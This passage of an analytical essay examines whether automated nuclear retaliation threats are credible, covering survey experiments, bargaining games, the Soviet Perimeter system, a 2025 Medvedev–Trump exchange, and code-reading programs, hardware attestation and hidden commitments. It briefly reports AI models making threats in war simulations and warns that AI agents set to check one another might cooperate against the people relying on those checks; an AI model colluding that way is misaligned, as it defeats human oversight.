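The other explanation is that an MP could more easily justify a retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine. This fits the surveys in which Americans forgave a president who backed down after receiving new information. Researchers could test this explanation by telling some MPs that the public knew about the machine and others that it was secret.

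People may also react to automation itself, whatever they think of the odds. In *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026), borrowers in a trust game were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated the lending decision. The drop was larger for an algorithm than for a human agent, even though the money at stake and what each side could observe were the same. Borrowers explained that the lender seemed to have put in little effort. This is a bad sign for automated promises, because automation made people less cooperative.

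The MPs' shift could also be due to chance. If automation had no effect, a difference that large would occur about 2% of the time, but the researchers tested three outcomes, which made a chance finding more likely. The same effect was not statistically significant in the larger second study.

### A verified machine and an announced one

The most important limit on all three studies is that, in their scenarios, intelligence agencies confirm that the machine exists and is switched on. This settles two of the five claims that a real counterparty has to judge. The wording of the first study also left no room for Putin to intervene. The studies therefore measure whether people believe a threat from a verified machine, rather than whether they believe a government's declaration that it has one.

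Schwartz and Horowitz chose this to compare both threats in a strong form, and they acknowledge that uncertainty about the system could make the automated threat less effective. The agencies also confirmed the human threat, but it needed much less confirmation because people already know that Putin exists and can order a launch.

Doubt about the machine could reduce the credibility that automation adds. If a respondent thinks there is a probability *b* that the machine is real and switched on, and otherwise treats the declaration as an ordinary threat from Putin, automation adds 12.3*b* points to the threat's credibility. The gain is 6.9 points when *b* is 0.56, the invented figure used earlier for the probability that the machine exists and is on, and 3.1 points when *b* is 0.25.

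The declaration could backfire. A respondent who thinks the machine is fake may conclude that Putin faked it because he was unwilling to launch himself. If this lowers the threat's credibility by 5 points among such respondents, the overall change is 12.3*b* − 5(1 − *b*), which is negative when *b* is below about 0.29.

In their magazine article, Schwartz and Horowitz give several reasons why *b* might be low. Leaders dislike giving up control, a state would not share its source code for fear of revealing a weakness, and a government that expects automation to help it has a reason to bluff. Other circumstances would raise *b*, such as a leader who is losing a war and ready to gamble, or an autocrat known to distrust the military. They add that recent progress in AI makes automated launch technically plausible. This helps a bluffing government as much as an honest one, because it shows only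 that someone could build such a system.

Schwartz and Horowitz also say their results suggest that a reasonable non-zero probability might be enough to make a state consider backing down. Their experiments can't show this, because no respondent had to judge a machine on partial evidence. It may still be true, and the arithmetic of thresholds supports it when the punishment is much larger than the gain.

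### Experiments with claims nobody can check

The closest test of an unverifiable claim used a human delegate. In *Lying about delegation*, Sutan and Vranceanu (2016) had students in Dijon play a version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and another can reject the offer, leaving everyone with nothing. The proposer could offer the responder either 80 or 30 of 200 units, or pay a third player to choose between these offers. This delegate earned more by choosing the low offer.

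In one version, lying was impossible, so every low offer came from a delegate. Responders accepted 66% of them. In another, proposers could make the low offer themselves and say that the delegate had made it. Here 43% of proposers lied, 20% delegated and 37% openly made the high offer. Of the 148 low offers that came with a claim of delegation, 116 were made by the proposers themselves. Responders could not tell which, and accepted 72% of the low offers whether the claim was true or false. The rise from 66% was too small to rule out chance, but acceptance did not collapse when the claims became unreliable.

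Lying therefore paid better than delegating. Sutan and Vranceanu calculate that proposers who lied averaged about 115 units and those who really delegated averaged 100, partly because a real delegate might choose the high offer. In a third version, delegates could refuse to join the lie, and 19% did. Even more proposers tried to lie (53%), and responders accepted at least 83% of the low offers, perhaps because they thought somebody in the chain had been honest.

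These results are only limited evidence that a government could bluff about having an automated system in a nuclear crisis. A responder in the game gets 30 units by accepting and nothing by refusing, so accepting pays more whether or not the claim about the delegate is true. The claim mostly shifts blame for the low offer. In a separate version without a delegate, responders accepted 54% of similar low offers, so many would have taken the money anyway. A NATO government that believed a false claim would give up Estonia needlessly, so it would have much more reason to ask for proof.

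Hiding a delegate who can carry out a threat seems to hurt the party the delegate represents. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, found that responders got a smaller share when they used a delegate the proposer could not observe. Proposers expected the unseen delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer. Someone facing a hidden program might likewise assume that it is less likely to carry out its threat than its owner says.

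*Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023) tested visible commitments. Responders announced the lowest offer they would accept and chose how much they would lose by backing down. Fewer than 40% chose a loss large enough to make the announcement fully credible, even though proposers conceded more to those who did. If most people keep a way out even when giving it up would help them, a rival has some further reason to suspect that the owner of a retaliation machine has kept one too.

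People may also make modest demands when a commitment is certain to hold. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs divided 12 euros after the responder visibly and irrevocably committed to a minimum share. A purely self-interested responder should have demanded 10 euros, but most asked for about half, and almost every pair reached a deal in the later rounds. Laboratory bargaining over a few euros may therefore reveal little about how people respond when someone uses a binding commitment to demand nearly everything.

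### Threats between AI models and threats with conventional weapons

In the King's College London simulations mentioned earlier, Kenneth Payne matched three leading language models against one another 21 times (Panda and Reddie, *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, 2026). *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the paper on these experiments, reports that the models made 285 threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27%.

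That figure is a strict measure of success for a deterrent threat, because it counts as a failure any case where an opponent had planned to escalate but instead stayed where it was. Threats by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude succeeded at about the same rate (27% and 29%), although Claude's conduct matched its words more closely. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and Claude only about 34, so the two-point gap amounts to less than one of Claude's threats.

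The models in these simulations made the threats themselves and could reverse them on the next turn. None of the figures compares a revocable threat with one that a fixed program would carry out. The simulations therefore provide evidence about AI leaders, but little about leaders who use a machine to bind themselves.

With conventional weapons, automation may weaken a threat by reducing what the sender risks. Sterbenz and Trager note in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* that autonomous weapons can enter enemy territory without endangering the attacker's own people. They argue that credible signals will still require traditional sacrifices, including risks to soldiers and civilians, so a state that sends drones shows less resolve than one that sends troops. Both this argument and the Estonian scenario could be right, because the scenario concerns a machine that takes away the sender's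 choice, not one that reduces the sender's risk.

Cheap weapons could still make a conventional threat more believable if they made war more popular at home. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* reports that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a proposed military intervention. Other surveys measure approval of autonomous weapons, including the cross-national experiment *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* Approval differs from belief, since someone can find a machine abhorrent and still be sure that it will fire.

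### An experiment that varies the evidence

Schwartz and Horowitz call for research on when people believe that a state has activated an automated system, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment yet. A study could keep the Estonian story and the trigger rule constant and vary only what respondents learn about the system.

| What respondents read | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
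| Putin makes the threat and mentions no machine | The starting point |
| Putin announces a machine | Whether a bare claim adds anything |
| Putin also releases film of a test | The value of a demonstration |
| Intelligence agencies think the machine is probably on | The effect of partial evidence |
| Intelligence agencies confirm that it is on | The effect of a verified machine |
| Intelligence agencies find no sign of a machine | Whether a suspected bluff backfires |

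Each respondent would read one version, estimate the chance of nuclear use, and then rate each of the five claims about the machine separately. The estimate would come first because asking about overrides beforehand might raise a doubt the respondent would not otherwise have had.

The study would need many more people than the original. If estimates of the chance of nuclear use have a standard deviation of 28 points, which is only a guess, about 83 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a 12.3-point effect. If a bare claim had half that effect, detecting it would take about 330 people per version, and if it had a quarter, about 1,330. A sample of 117 MPs is too small to divide six ways, so a study of MPs could compare only two or three versions.

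Repeating the study with other threats would be just as useful. The Estonia scenario involves an offensive threat against a nuclear-armed country with a duty to an ally, and Schwartz and Horowitz say it could be called either deterrence or compellence. A threat to retaliate for the destruction of Moscow is believable without a machine, so automation might add little credibility. It might add more to a threat of nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack, because few people would expect a leader to carry that out.

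In a laboratory game, unlike in a survey, believing a bluff could cost participants real money. Suppose two players start with 10 euros each, and the target can take 3 from the sender. The sender can pay 1 euro to install a program that destroys 6 euros of each player's money if the target does this, or keep the euro and falsely claim to have installed it. A target who takes the money ends up with 13 euros if the claim is false and 7 if it is true, so a target who cares only about average earnings should not take it if the claim is more likely true than false. Some targets would see only the claim, others a report that is right 80% of the time, and others proof. In another version, a paid stranger with the same instructions would replace the program, to separate the effect of automation from the effect of giving up control.

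## Why the Soviet Union kept its automated retaliation system secret

The subjects of all these experiments were at least told that a machine or a delegate existed, but Moscow told American leaders nothing about Perimeter, the nuclear retaliation system that the Soviet Union brought into service in January 1985. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the title character complains to a Soviet ambassador that a doomsday machine is pointless if it is kept secret, and Ron Rosenbaum raised the same complaint in *Slate*.

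Soviet planners understood that deterrence depends on what the other side believes. According to *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), they described their aim as "not to allow" the United States to believe that it could strike without suffering a devastating reply. At least one senior official applied this reasoning to automation. In a 1985 internal document, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's military industry department, complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system had not received enough attention, and added in brackets that the plan involved notifying the adversary.

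### From a crisis to a launch

The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared decapitation, a strike that kills a country's leaders before they can order a reply. In 1980 President Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), which put the Soviet leadership among the targets of American missiles, and officials leaked that part so Moscow would know. The United States was also preparing to base Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The journalist David Hoffman, author of *The Dead Hand*, told Daily Kos (2009) that the Kremlin feared these could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes.

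The system stayed off until someone switched it on in a crisis. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes this step as a message from the General Staff, the top military command, to a special radio station. The message carried part of the code that normally kept lower ranks from launching missiles on their own.

Once the system was on, sensors monitored for the light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure of nuclear explosions. If they registered an attack, the system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. A working link meant somebody alive could still order retaliation. Valery Yarynich, who helped develop Perimeter, told *Wired* that the system would shut down if the link held and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack.

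If the link to the leadership was cut, authority to launch passed to duty officers in a bunker. Hoffman describes three or four of them in a concrete globe deep underground, checking three conditions: the switch was on, the lines to the Kremlin and the commanders were cut, and there was evidence of nuclear strikes.

The officers would have fired the combat missiles indirectly, by launching command rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. During a flight of about 30 minutes, the command rockets would have passed over the missile fields and broadcast the order to fire. Blair says the combat missiles could fire on this signal without help from their crews. The command rockets' silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, more than twice the figure one Soviet general gave for the combat missiles.

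### How automatic it was

All the witnesses agree that a person had to switch the system on. They disagree about whether anybody had to decide anything afterwards.

Most of the Soviet testimony comes from interviews that BDM, an American contractor, conducted for the Pentagon. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) contains the interview records. Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, relied on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and on American officials who confirmed key details. The journalist Nicholas Thompson wrote about Perimeter in *Wired* in 2009 and summarised his findings in a radio interview carried by KPBS.

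| Witness | Position | Account of the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin, 1992 | Former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces | Sensors launch the command rockets, and nobody has to push a button |
| Andrian Danilevich, 1992 | Former adviser on doctrine to the General Staff | The Soviet side considered automatic triggers too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped work on them |
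| Vitalii Kataev, 1993 | Former Central Committee official | Leaders can order the launch, or lift a central block and leave it to automatic triggers |
| Viktor Surikov, 1993 | Former deputy director of a missile research institute | He designed the automatic trigger, but the military leadership rejected it |
| Blair, 1993 | American analyst | A small team carries out mechanical procedures, and the rest is automatic |
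| Hoffman, 2009 | Journalist | Officers in the bunker launch, because planners had dropped the fully automatic version |
| Thompson, 2009 | Journalist | A junior official in a bunker receives the power to launch |

Korobushin and Kataev, the two Soviet witnesses whose testimony supports the existence of an automatic launch system, are less independent than they look. Korobushin gave his interview in Kataev's office, and Kataev joined in. Hines and colleagues say they tried to interview people alone so that one account would not influence another, but could not always do so.

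Korobushin also had a motive to exaggerate, because he had just heard about an American plan to kill his leaders and had reason to claim that it could never have worked. He brought up the machine when Hines asked whether PD-59 had influenced the General Staff, and said that the American policy "would have been futile". Hines remembers him revealing the machine "somewhat spontaneously and with anger".

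Surikov's testimony contradicts Korobushin's. He told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed the trigger, including its sensors, and that his institute's director and the party secretary for military industry had approved it. But he said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, turned it down on Korobushin's advice. Surikov had nothing obvious to gain by saying his own invention was never built, though he might not have known if another institute had built a different trigger.

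Belyakov's complaint supports Surikov and Danilevich, and because it dates from 1985, it was not made to impress an American interviewer. An official in his position is unlikely to have asked for more attention to a fully automatic system if the rocket forces already had one. By 2007, Blair was also describing the retaliation as semi-automatic.

Hines concludes that the Soviet Union very probably deployed the command rockets, and that engineers got no further with the automatic trigger than a design and possibly a prototype. The evidence for the rockets is stronger because the Soviet Union flew them seven times between 1979 and 1986. Most likely, the version that entered service combined command rockets with a crew in a bunker, and the crewless version never went into service. It is still unclear whether anyone connected a sensor trigger to the rockets, and how much choice the crew had.

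Whether the crew could refuse to launch matters a great deal to a rival. If Blair is right that the officers only carried out procedures, Perimeter was close to a true automated commitment. If Hoffman and Thompson are right, its threat depended on whether a few officers would agree to kill millions of people after their own country had been destroyed, with no superior left to punish them for refusing. If the Soviet Union had announced that system honestly, Washington would have learned that human reluctance could still prevent retaliation, though the decision now lay with officers in a bunker instead of leaders in the Kremlin.

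### How the secret came out

American intelligence observed Perimeter in operation on 13 November 1984, before anyone in Washington knew what it was. It tracked two Soviet long-range missiles, launched 40 minutes apart, in what looked like a routine test. Blair later reconstructed the sequence. The General Staff, working from a mock war room in Leningrad, activated the radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

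Anyone tracking the missiles could see two flights but could not tell that one had caused the other. Even an analyst who intercepted the radio signal and guessed its meaning would have learned only that a rocket could pass on an order, which American command rockets could also do. Perimeter was unusual because its launch order needed no living leader, but that order originated on the ground, where someone observing the flights could not see how it was given.

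Blair's article appeared in the *New York Times* in October 1993, almost two years after the Soviet Union had collapsed. *The Independent* reported the next day that there was a doomsday machine, if this respected expert "is to be believed". The BDM interviews dated from the same period, but the public could not read them until Burr and Savranskaya (2009) released them through the National Security Archive in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Hoffman's book and Thompson's article came out in the same month as that release.

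After sixteen years of published evidence, the system was still little known. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) still explained to readers that the machine wasn't science fiction. When Thompson told James Woolsey, who was director of the CIA when Blair's article appeared, about the system, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that," according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009). George Shultz, secretary of state when Perimeter went into service, had not heard of it either.

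### Habit

Soviet officials may never have decided to hide Perimeter, because military projects were secret by default. The military did not even tell Soviet diplomats about it. Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead Soviet arms negotiator when engineers were creating the system, told Thompson that he had never heard of it.

Politicians would have had to decide whether to announce the system, and they had largely stopped thinking about nuclear war plans. Danilevich told Hines about an exercise in 1972 in which Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had to press a button for a mock retaliatory strike. Brezhnev turned pale, his hand shook, and he asked his defence minister several times whether this was definitely an exercise. According to Danilevich, the political leadership took part in no more nuclear exercises up to 1990 and left the General Staff to work out its scenarios alone.

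The officers in charge thought more about launching missiles than about persuading Americans, and an organisation that thinks this way can build an excellent deterrent without seeing any reason to disclose it. When asked whether Soviet strategy used the term "deterrence", Korobushin said that perhaps the leadership had such a concept, but that the military had based its calculations on launching a reply before the enemy's missiles landed.

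A habit of secrecy can't be the whole explanation, though. Soviet leaders talked about their rockets when it suited them, as Khrushchev did to Harriman in 1959. Belyakov's document also shows that the idea of telling the adversary had reached the Central Committee.

### Fear of countermeasures

Thompson and Hoffman both suggest that the Soviet Union feared what the United States would do if it knew about the system. Hoffman admits that he has no proof of this motive, but it fits Soviet experts' doubts about their own communications. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired the rocket forces' committee on science and technology, told Hines that a single military cable connected Moscow with the Far East. He calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only 2% of its missiles after a full-scale attack, while the rocket forces' institute estimated 10%.

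Perimeter was supposed to remedy this weakness, but it had weak points too. An attacker who knew about the system could target the bunker, the antenna or the handful of command rockets. One who knew the trigger rule might not have to destroy anything. The officers could not take over while the link to the General Staff was live, so a false signal on that link might have been enough to keep the system from activating.

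An honest description of Perimeter would have revealed a worse weakness, that it was normally off. Korobushin mentioned this to reassure Hines, who had asked whether an earthquake could set it off. But a rival who learned this in 1985 would have known that Perimeter offered no protection against an attack that came before anyone had a reason to switch it on. The Soviet Union could have pretended that the system was always on, but that would have been a bluff, even though the system existed.

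This is the strongest reason for active concealment, but it justifies hiding sites, codes and trigger conditions more clearly than it justifies hiding the system's existence.

### Fear of alarming the other side

Disclosing the system would also have been bad publicity. The Soviet Union was campaigning against the deployment of Pershing missiles in Europe, and its official position, as the military analyst Vitalii Tsygichko explained to Hines, was that it did not threaten anyone. News that it had arranged to destroy the United States without the involvement of Soviet leaders would have helped the governments that wanted the missiles deployed.

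None of the Soviet officials in these accounts gives this as a reason, so it remains a guess. It also assumes that secrecy was less dangerous than disclosure, which Hoffman and Yarynich both deny. Hoffman argues that when both sides are ready to launch within minutes, each needs to know about such a system before it considers an attack. An American president who expected a strike on Moscow to paralyse the Soviet missile force would have been fatally mistaken, and only the Soviet government could have corrected that mistake.

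### A machine to restrain its owners

Thompson offers another explanation, that Perimeter was most useful for restraining Soviet leaders. Alexander Zheleznyakov, whom he quotes in *Wired*, said its purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". A Soviet leader whose radar showed incoming missiles would have had a few minutes to decide whether to launch. The warning might be false, as a Soviet satellite warning was in September 1983, but waiting might leave nobody to retaliate if the attack was real. With Perimeter, the leader could switch the system on and wait.

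Suppose a leader thinks that starting a nuclear war by mistake would be as bad as failing to answer a real attack, and counts each as a loss of 1. If a warning of an attack is true with probability *q*, launching at once has an expected loss of 1 − *q*, and waiting has an expected loss of *q*. The leader therefore launches if *q* is above 0.5.

Now suppose that Perimeter would carry out the retaliation with probability *w* after the leader's death. Waiting then has an expected loss of only *q*(1 − *w*), and the leader launches only if

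*q* > 1/(2 − *w*).

With *w* = 0.8, the threshold for launching rises from 0.5 to 0.83. A leader who is 70% sure that the attack is real would therefore wait if Perimeter were in place, but would launch if it were not.

This calculation does not depend on what Americans believe. The machine changes the behaviour of the Soviet leader, who can judge much better than any foreigner whether it exists, is on and works. He can question the engineers, watch a test and give the order to activate it. Telling the United States would not restrain him further, and if it led to countermeasures, it would lower *w* and make him quicker to launch.

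The benefit would have been greatest against the Pershings. Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that Soviet radar could confirm an attack by long-range missiles about 14 minutes before the first impact, and that an order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites. Leaders could therefore deliberate for more than ten minutes and still fire in time. A Pershing would arrive six to ten minutes after launch, too soon to allow that much deliberation.

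It is less certain that restraint was the original purpose. The people who describe it this way spoke after the Cold War, when a designer would naturally prefer to have built a safety device. Korobushin, who was responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, said their main objective was to launch as soon as they detected an attack. He presented the Dead Hand as an answer to decapitation and did not mention restraining hotheads. A system built to guarantee retaliation would also calm a nervous leader, so both purposes may be genuine.

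Restraint also explains only why the Soviet Union could keep Perimeter secret and still benefit from it. It gave Moscow no reason to hide the system, since a leader could have waited just as calmly if Washington had known. Most likely, Moscow kept Perimeter secret because the system had a use that didn't depend on other countries knowing about it, disclosure carried a military risk, and no politician was paying enough attention to overrule the habit of secrecy.

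### American secrecy and the torpedo on B-59

The United States had a similar arrangement that relied less on machines. Blair reports that, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Strategists call this predelegation. Washington kept the instructions secret, and their conditions were nearly the same as those on the checklist in the Soviet bunker.

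The United States publicised its airborne command post, an aircraft that stayed aloft around the clock so that somebody could order a reply if Washington was destroyed. Thompson told KPBS that its effect was "not that different" from Perimeter's, and that the Americans publicised it to deter a Soviet strike. Knowing about it did not help an attacker much, because it kept moving. Publishing the predelegation orders would have been more awkward, because it would have revealed to Americans and their allies that generals could fire nuclear weapons without the president. Moscow would have learned little, since Soviet planners could already guess that surviving American generals would shoot back.

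Secrecy was far more dangerous in the case of B-59, a Soviet submarine near Cuba during the missile crisis of 1962. B-59 and three other submarines of its class each carried a 15-kiloton nuclear torpedo. The US Navy assumed submarines of this type had no nuclear weapons. On 27 October its ships dropped practice depth charges and hand grenades to make B-59 surface. The captain believed he was under attack and said he would prepare the torpedo, but a senior officer on board talked him out of it.

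If the American sailors had known about the torpedo, they would probably have handled the submarine more carefully, and disclosure would have exposed little that they could exploit. Perimeter's secrecy was less likely to cause such an accident, because the Americans could not have triggered the system by harassing a ship. They would have had to explode nuclear weapons on Soviet territory, which ordinary fear of retaliation already discouraged.

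### When disclosure pays

The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) that revealing a secret capability can influence a rival but also gives the rival a chance to counter it. Disclosure is therefore more attractive when the rival would struggle to respond, or when the owner has other ways to do the same job if the rival does respond.

Whether announcing an automated retaliation system helps also depends on what the rival already believes. In the earlier military example, the counterparty holds back if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 0.1. If American planners already put the chance of Soviet retaliation after a decapitating strike at 0.3, they are deterred without hearing about Perimeter, and an announcement can only help them attack Perimeter. If they put the chance at 0.05, they are not deterred, and an announcement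 might prevent the strike.

Suppose the planners think there is a 0.4 probability that the announced machine is real, and that it would work with probability *w* after they had done their best to counter it. The chance of retaliation becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4*w*.

At *w* = 0.5 this is 0.24, so the announcement deters them. At *w* = 0.1 it is 0.088, so they still attack, and Moscow has exposed its machine without any benefit. In this example, disclosure benefits Moscow if the machine has more than about a 13% chance of surviving countermeasures.

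A government can improve these odds by revealing that a weapon exists and hiding the details. Pakistan openly tested its short-range Nasr missile in 2011 and said it could carry a nuclear warhead, but has concealed how many it has, where they are and exactly what would make it use them. Perimeter's existence would have been harder to establish than a missile's, because its important parts were orders, codes and communication links. But the Soviet Union had a good opportunity to provide some evidence on 13 November 1984, when it tested whether one rocket could launch another by radio. If it had announced the test beforehand, American intelligence could have checked the announcement against its own tracking, which would have been evidence for the relay but not for the trigger.

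The United States took the opposite approach with PD-59, leaking that Soviet leaders were targets in order to frighten them. The leak also gave those leaders another reason to make sure that their missiles could be fired without them, although it did not prompt the work on the command rockets, which had begun in 1974. Because Moscow kept its system secret, Washington had no way to learn that killing the Soviet leadership might achieve much less than it hoped.

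### Talking about the Dead Hand in public

Russian officials have since become more open about the system. In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the missile forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter was operational. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said that it might become ineffective once the United States left the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. Karakaev's statement is weak evidence, since he would say the same if the system no longer worked. Yesin's is slightly better evidence that a working system exists, because he was admitting a weakness, although he may have wanted to build support for new weapons.

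Some Western analysts take the system seriously. In a study of how nuclear war might start by accident, RAND treats the Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three main routes. RAND says the system can launch without real-time commands from national leaders.

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American equivalent of Perimeter in *War on the Rocks*. They argued that faster weapons were leaving a president too little time to respond, and that the United States might need an artificial intelligence system with responses chosen in advance. The Pershing missiles had posed the same problem for Moscow. An American system would be hard to keep secret the way Perimeter was, because its advocates have already argued for it in public. Rivals would probably learn that it existed long before they could find out whether it was switched on.

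The best-known recent reference came from Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president and now deputy chair of Russia's security council. In July 2025 President Trump shortened his deadline for Russia to accept a ceasefire in Ukraine or face sanctions. Medvedev called the ultimatum a step towards war, and Trump told him to watch his words. Medvedev then alluded to the Dead Hand in a post usually dated to 31 July, though Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* dates it to the following morning. On 1 August Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines "to be positioned in the appropriate regions".

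Trump's response appears to be only weak evidence that he believed in the Dead Hand. He said that he was acting in case Medvedev's "foolish and inflammatory statements are more than just that". He did not mention the system, and he had been quarrelling with Medvedev for days. Suppose he was 60% likely to respond this way if he took the system seriously and 50% likely if he thought it was bluster. An observer who started with even odds should then raise the chance that he took it seriously only to about 55%.

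Medvedev's remark was also too vague to count as a declared automated commitment. He named a system but did not say that anyone had switched it on or what would trigger it. Every published account describes the trigger as a nuclear attack on Russia, whereas Trump was threatening sanctions. Someone certain that Perimeter works could therefore still impose sanctions without fear of setting it off.

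Trump's reply is just as hard to check. Heather Williams points out in CSIS's *What Trump's Submarine Threat and Russia's INF Exit Really Mean* that nobody outside the government can confirm the order, since missile submarines are valuable because they are hard to find. The United States usually has four or five of them on patrol, so Trump could have made the announcement without moving any. He also did not say whether he meant nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered submarines. Williams considers both men's posts cheap talk, written mainly for audiences at home.

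## Proving what a program will do without revealing everything

Trump could not have proved that the submarines had moved without helping Russia find them. The owner of a program has more options and can publish the code, prove something about the code while keeping the rest secret, or make the program act through a mechanism both sides have checked.

### Programs that read each other

In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz used the prisoner's dilemma to study full transparency. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

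Now suppose each player submits a program that reads the other program's code before choosing. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes Tennenholtz's example, CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. A player who switches to a different program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. The pair of programs is therefore a program equilibrium, and it sustains cooperation even though the players meet only once.

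CliqueBot would defect against a copy of itself with one extra space. A later program, DupocBot (short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), avoids this problem by searching for a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit it, because it cooperates only after finding such a proof. Two copies can cooperate even though each needs proof that the other will, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X. Here, X is the claim that both copies cooperate. If a short enough proof of X exists, both copies will find it and cooperate, which makes X true. The system can prove this from the code alone, so by the theorem it can also prove X. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies do cooperate if their search limit is high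 enough.

Kalai and co-authors showed in 2010 that conditional commitments in a two-player game can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure without the other's help. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that players can normally reach such outcomes only by playing the game repeatedly.

Some of these outcomes are very unequal. Suppose one program cooperates with a particular partner program only half the time, the partner always cooperates with it, and both defect against any other program. The first player's average payoff is 4 and the second's is 1.5. The second player can't do better by submitting a different program, because that would earn at most 1. Readable code can therefore make an extortionate demand as binding as a fair bargain.

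Duclaux and colleagues also tested programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. They warn that transparency might also lead AI agents that are supposed to check one another to cooperate against the people relying on those checks.

All these results assume that the code a player reads is the code that will run, but a government could publish one launch program and run another.

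### Why the code of a neural network reveals little

Someone reading a twenty-line launch program can find the line that contains the trigger, but a large neural network has no such line because its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical weights. Lin and colleagues point out that different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. Even a complete copy of the network would not show a rival how the network would behave in a crisis that nobody has tested.

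By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Proofs about particular programs are still possible, so an owner who wants others to believe a trigger rule can write it in a form that makes it easy to prove what the rule will do.

Lin and colleagues propose that language models write their strategies as ordinary source code, which other language models read and respond to. This worked in several coordination games and in a simulated foraging task, where the players had little reason to deceive each other. The code that controls a rival's launch is a harder case, because its author might write it to mislead the reader.

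Leskelä doubts that greater intelligence would solve the problem. Researchers had mapped all 302 neurons of a nematode worm and still could not explain most of its behaviour. An agent could also set something up in its surroundings before opening itself to inspection. For example, the owner of an honest purchasing program could first give a second program access to the same bank account.

### Attestation by secure hardware

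Attestation shows which program is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the rest of the computer cannot read or alter. When a program starts there, the chip computes a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a secret key. A counterparty can check the signature remotely and compare the fingerprint with that of a program it has already examined.

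*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) lists versions of this technology from Intel, AMD and ARM, and cites tests in which Nvidia's secure graphics processors ran language models at most 7% slower than usual, so the method is practical for large models. Attestation can show that the network running today is the one the counterparty tested last week, though it doesn't explain what that network will do.

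The counterparty still has to trust the chip's maker and the chip's defences. Researchers have extracted secrets from such chips by timing their memory caches, exploiting calculations that processors make in advance, and watching which parts of memory a program uses. The owner of a declared machine is well placed to steal the signing key, because the chip is in its own building, and could then use the key to attest to a program that was not running.

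The same hardware can support a promise to forget, which people cannot make credibly. Schlegel and Sun discuss a buyer who wants to inspect information before paying, and a seller who fears the buyer will read it and leave without paying. The buyer can send an AI agent into the protected environment to judge the information, on the condition that the hardware erases what the agent learned if there is no sale. A rival's agent could similarly read a secret trigger rule, report only whether it matched the public declaration, and forget the rest.

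### Committing to a hidden rule

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) uses such proofs to let a seller commit to a price that the buyer can't see. If the buyer's offer is too low, the buyer learns only that the price was higher.

The seller writes the price in binary and commits to each digit separately. Both sides know two numbers, *g* and *h*. For each digit, the seller raises *g* (for a 0) or *h* (for a 1) to a secret random power, divides the result by a large prime, and sends the buyer the remainder.

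A toy version uses the prime 7, with *g* = 2 and *h* = 4. If the seller sends 4, the digit could be 0, because 2² = 4, or 1, because 4¹ = 4, and the buyer can't tell which. With such small numbers, the seller could cheat by claiming either digit later. With a prime hundreds of digits long, the seller knows the power it used but can't feasibly compute one that works for the other digit. Once the buyer has named a value, the seller announces the outcome and proves that it follows from the committed price.

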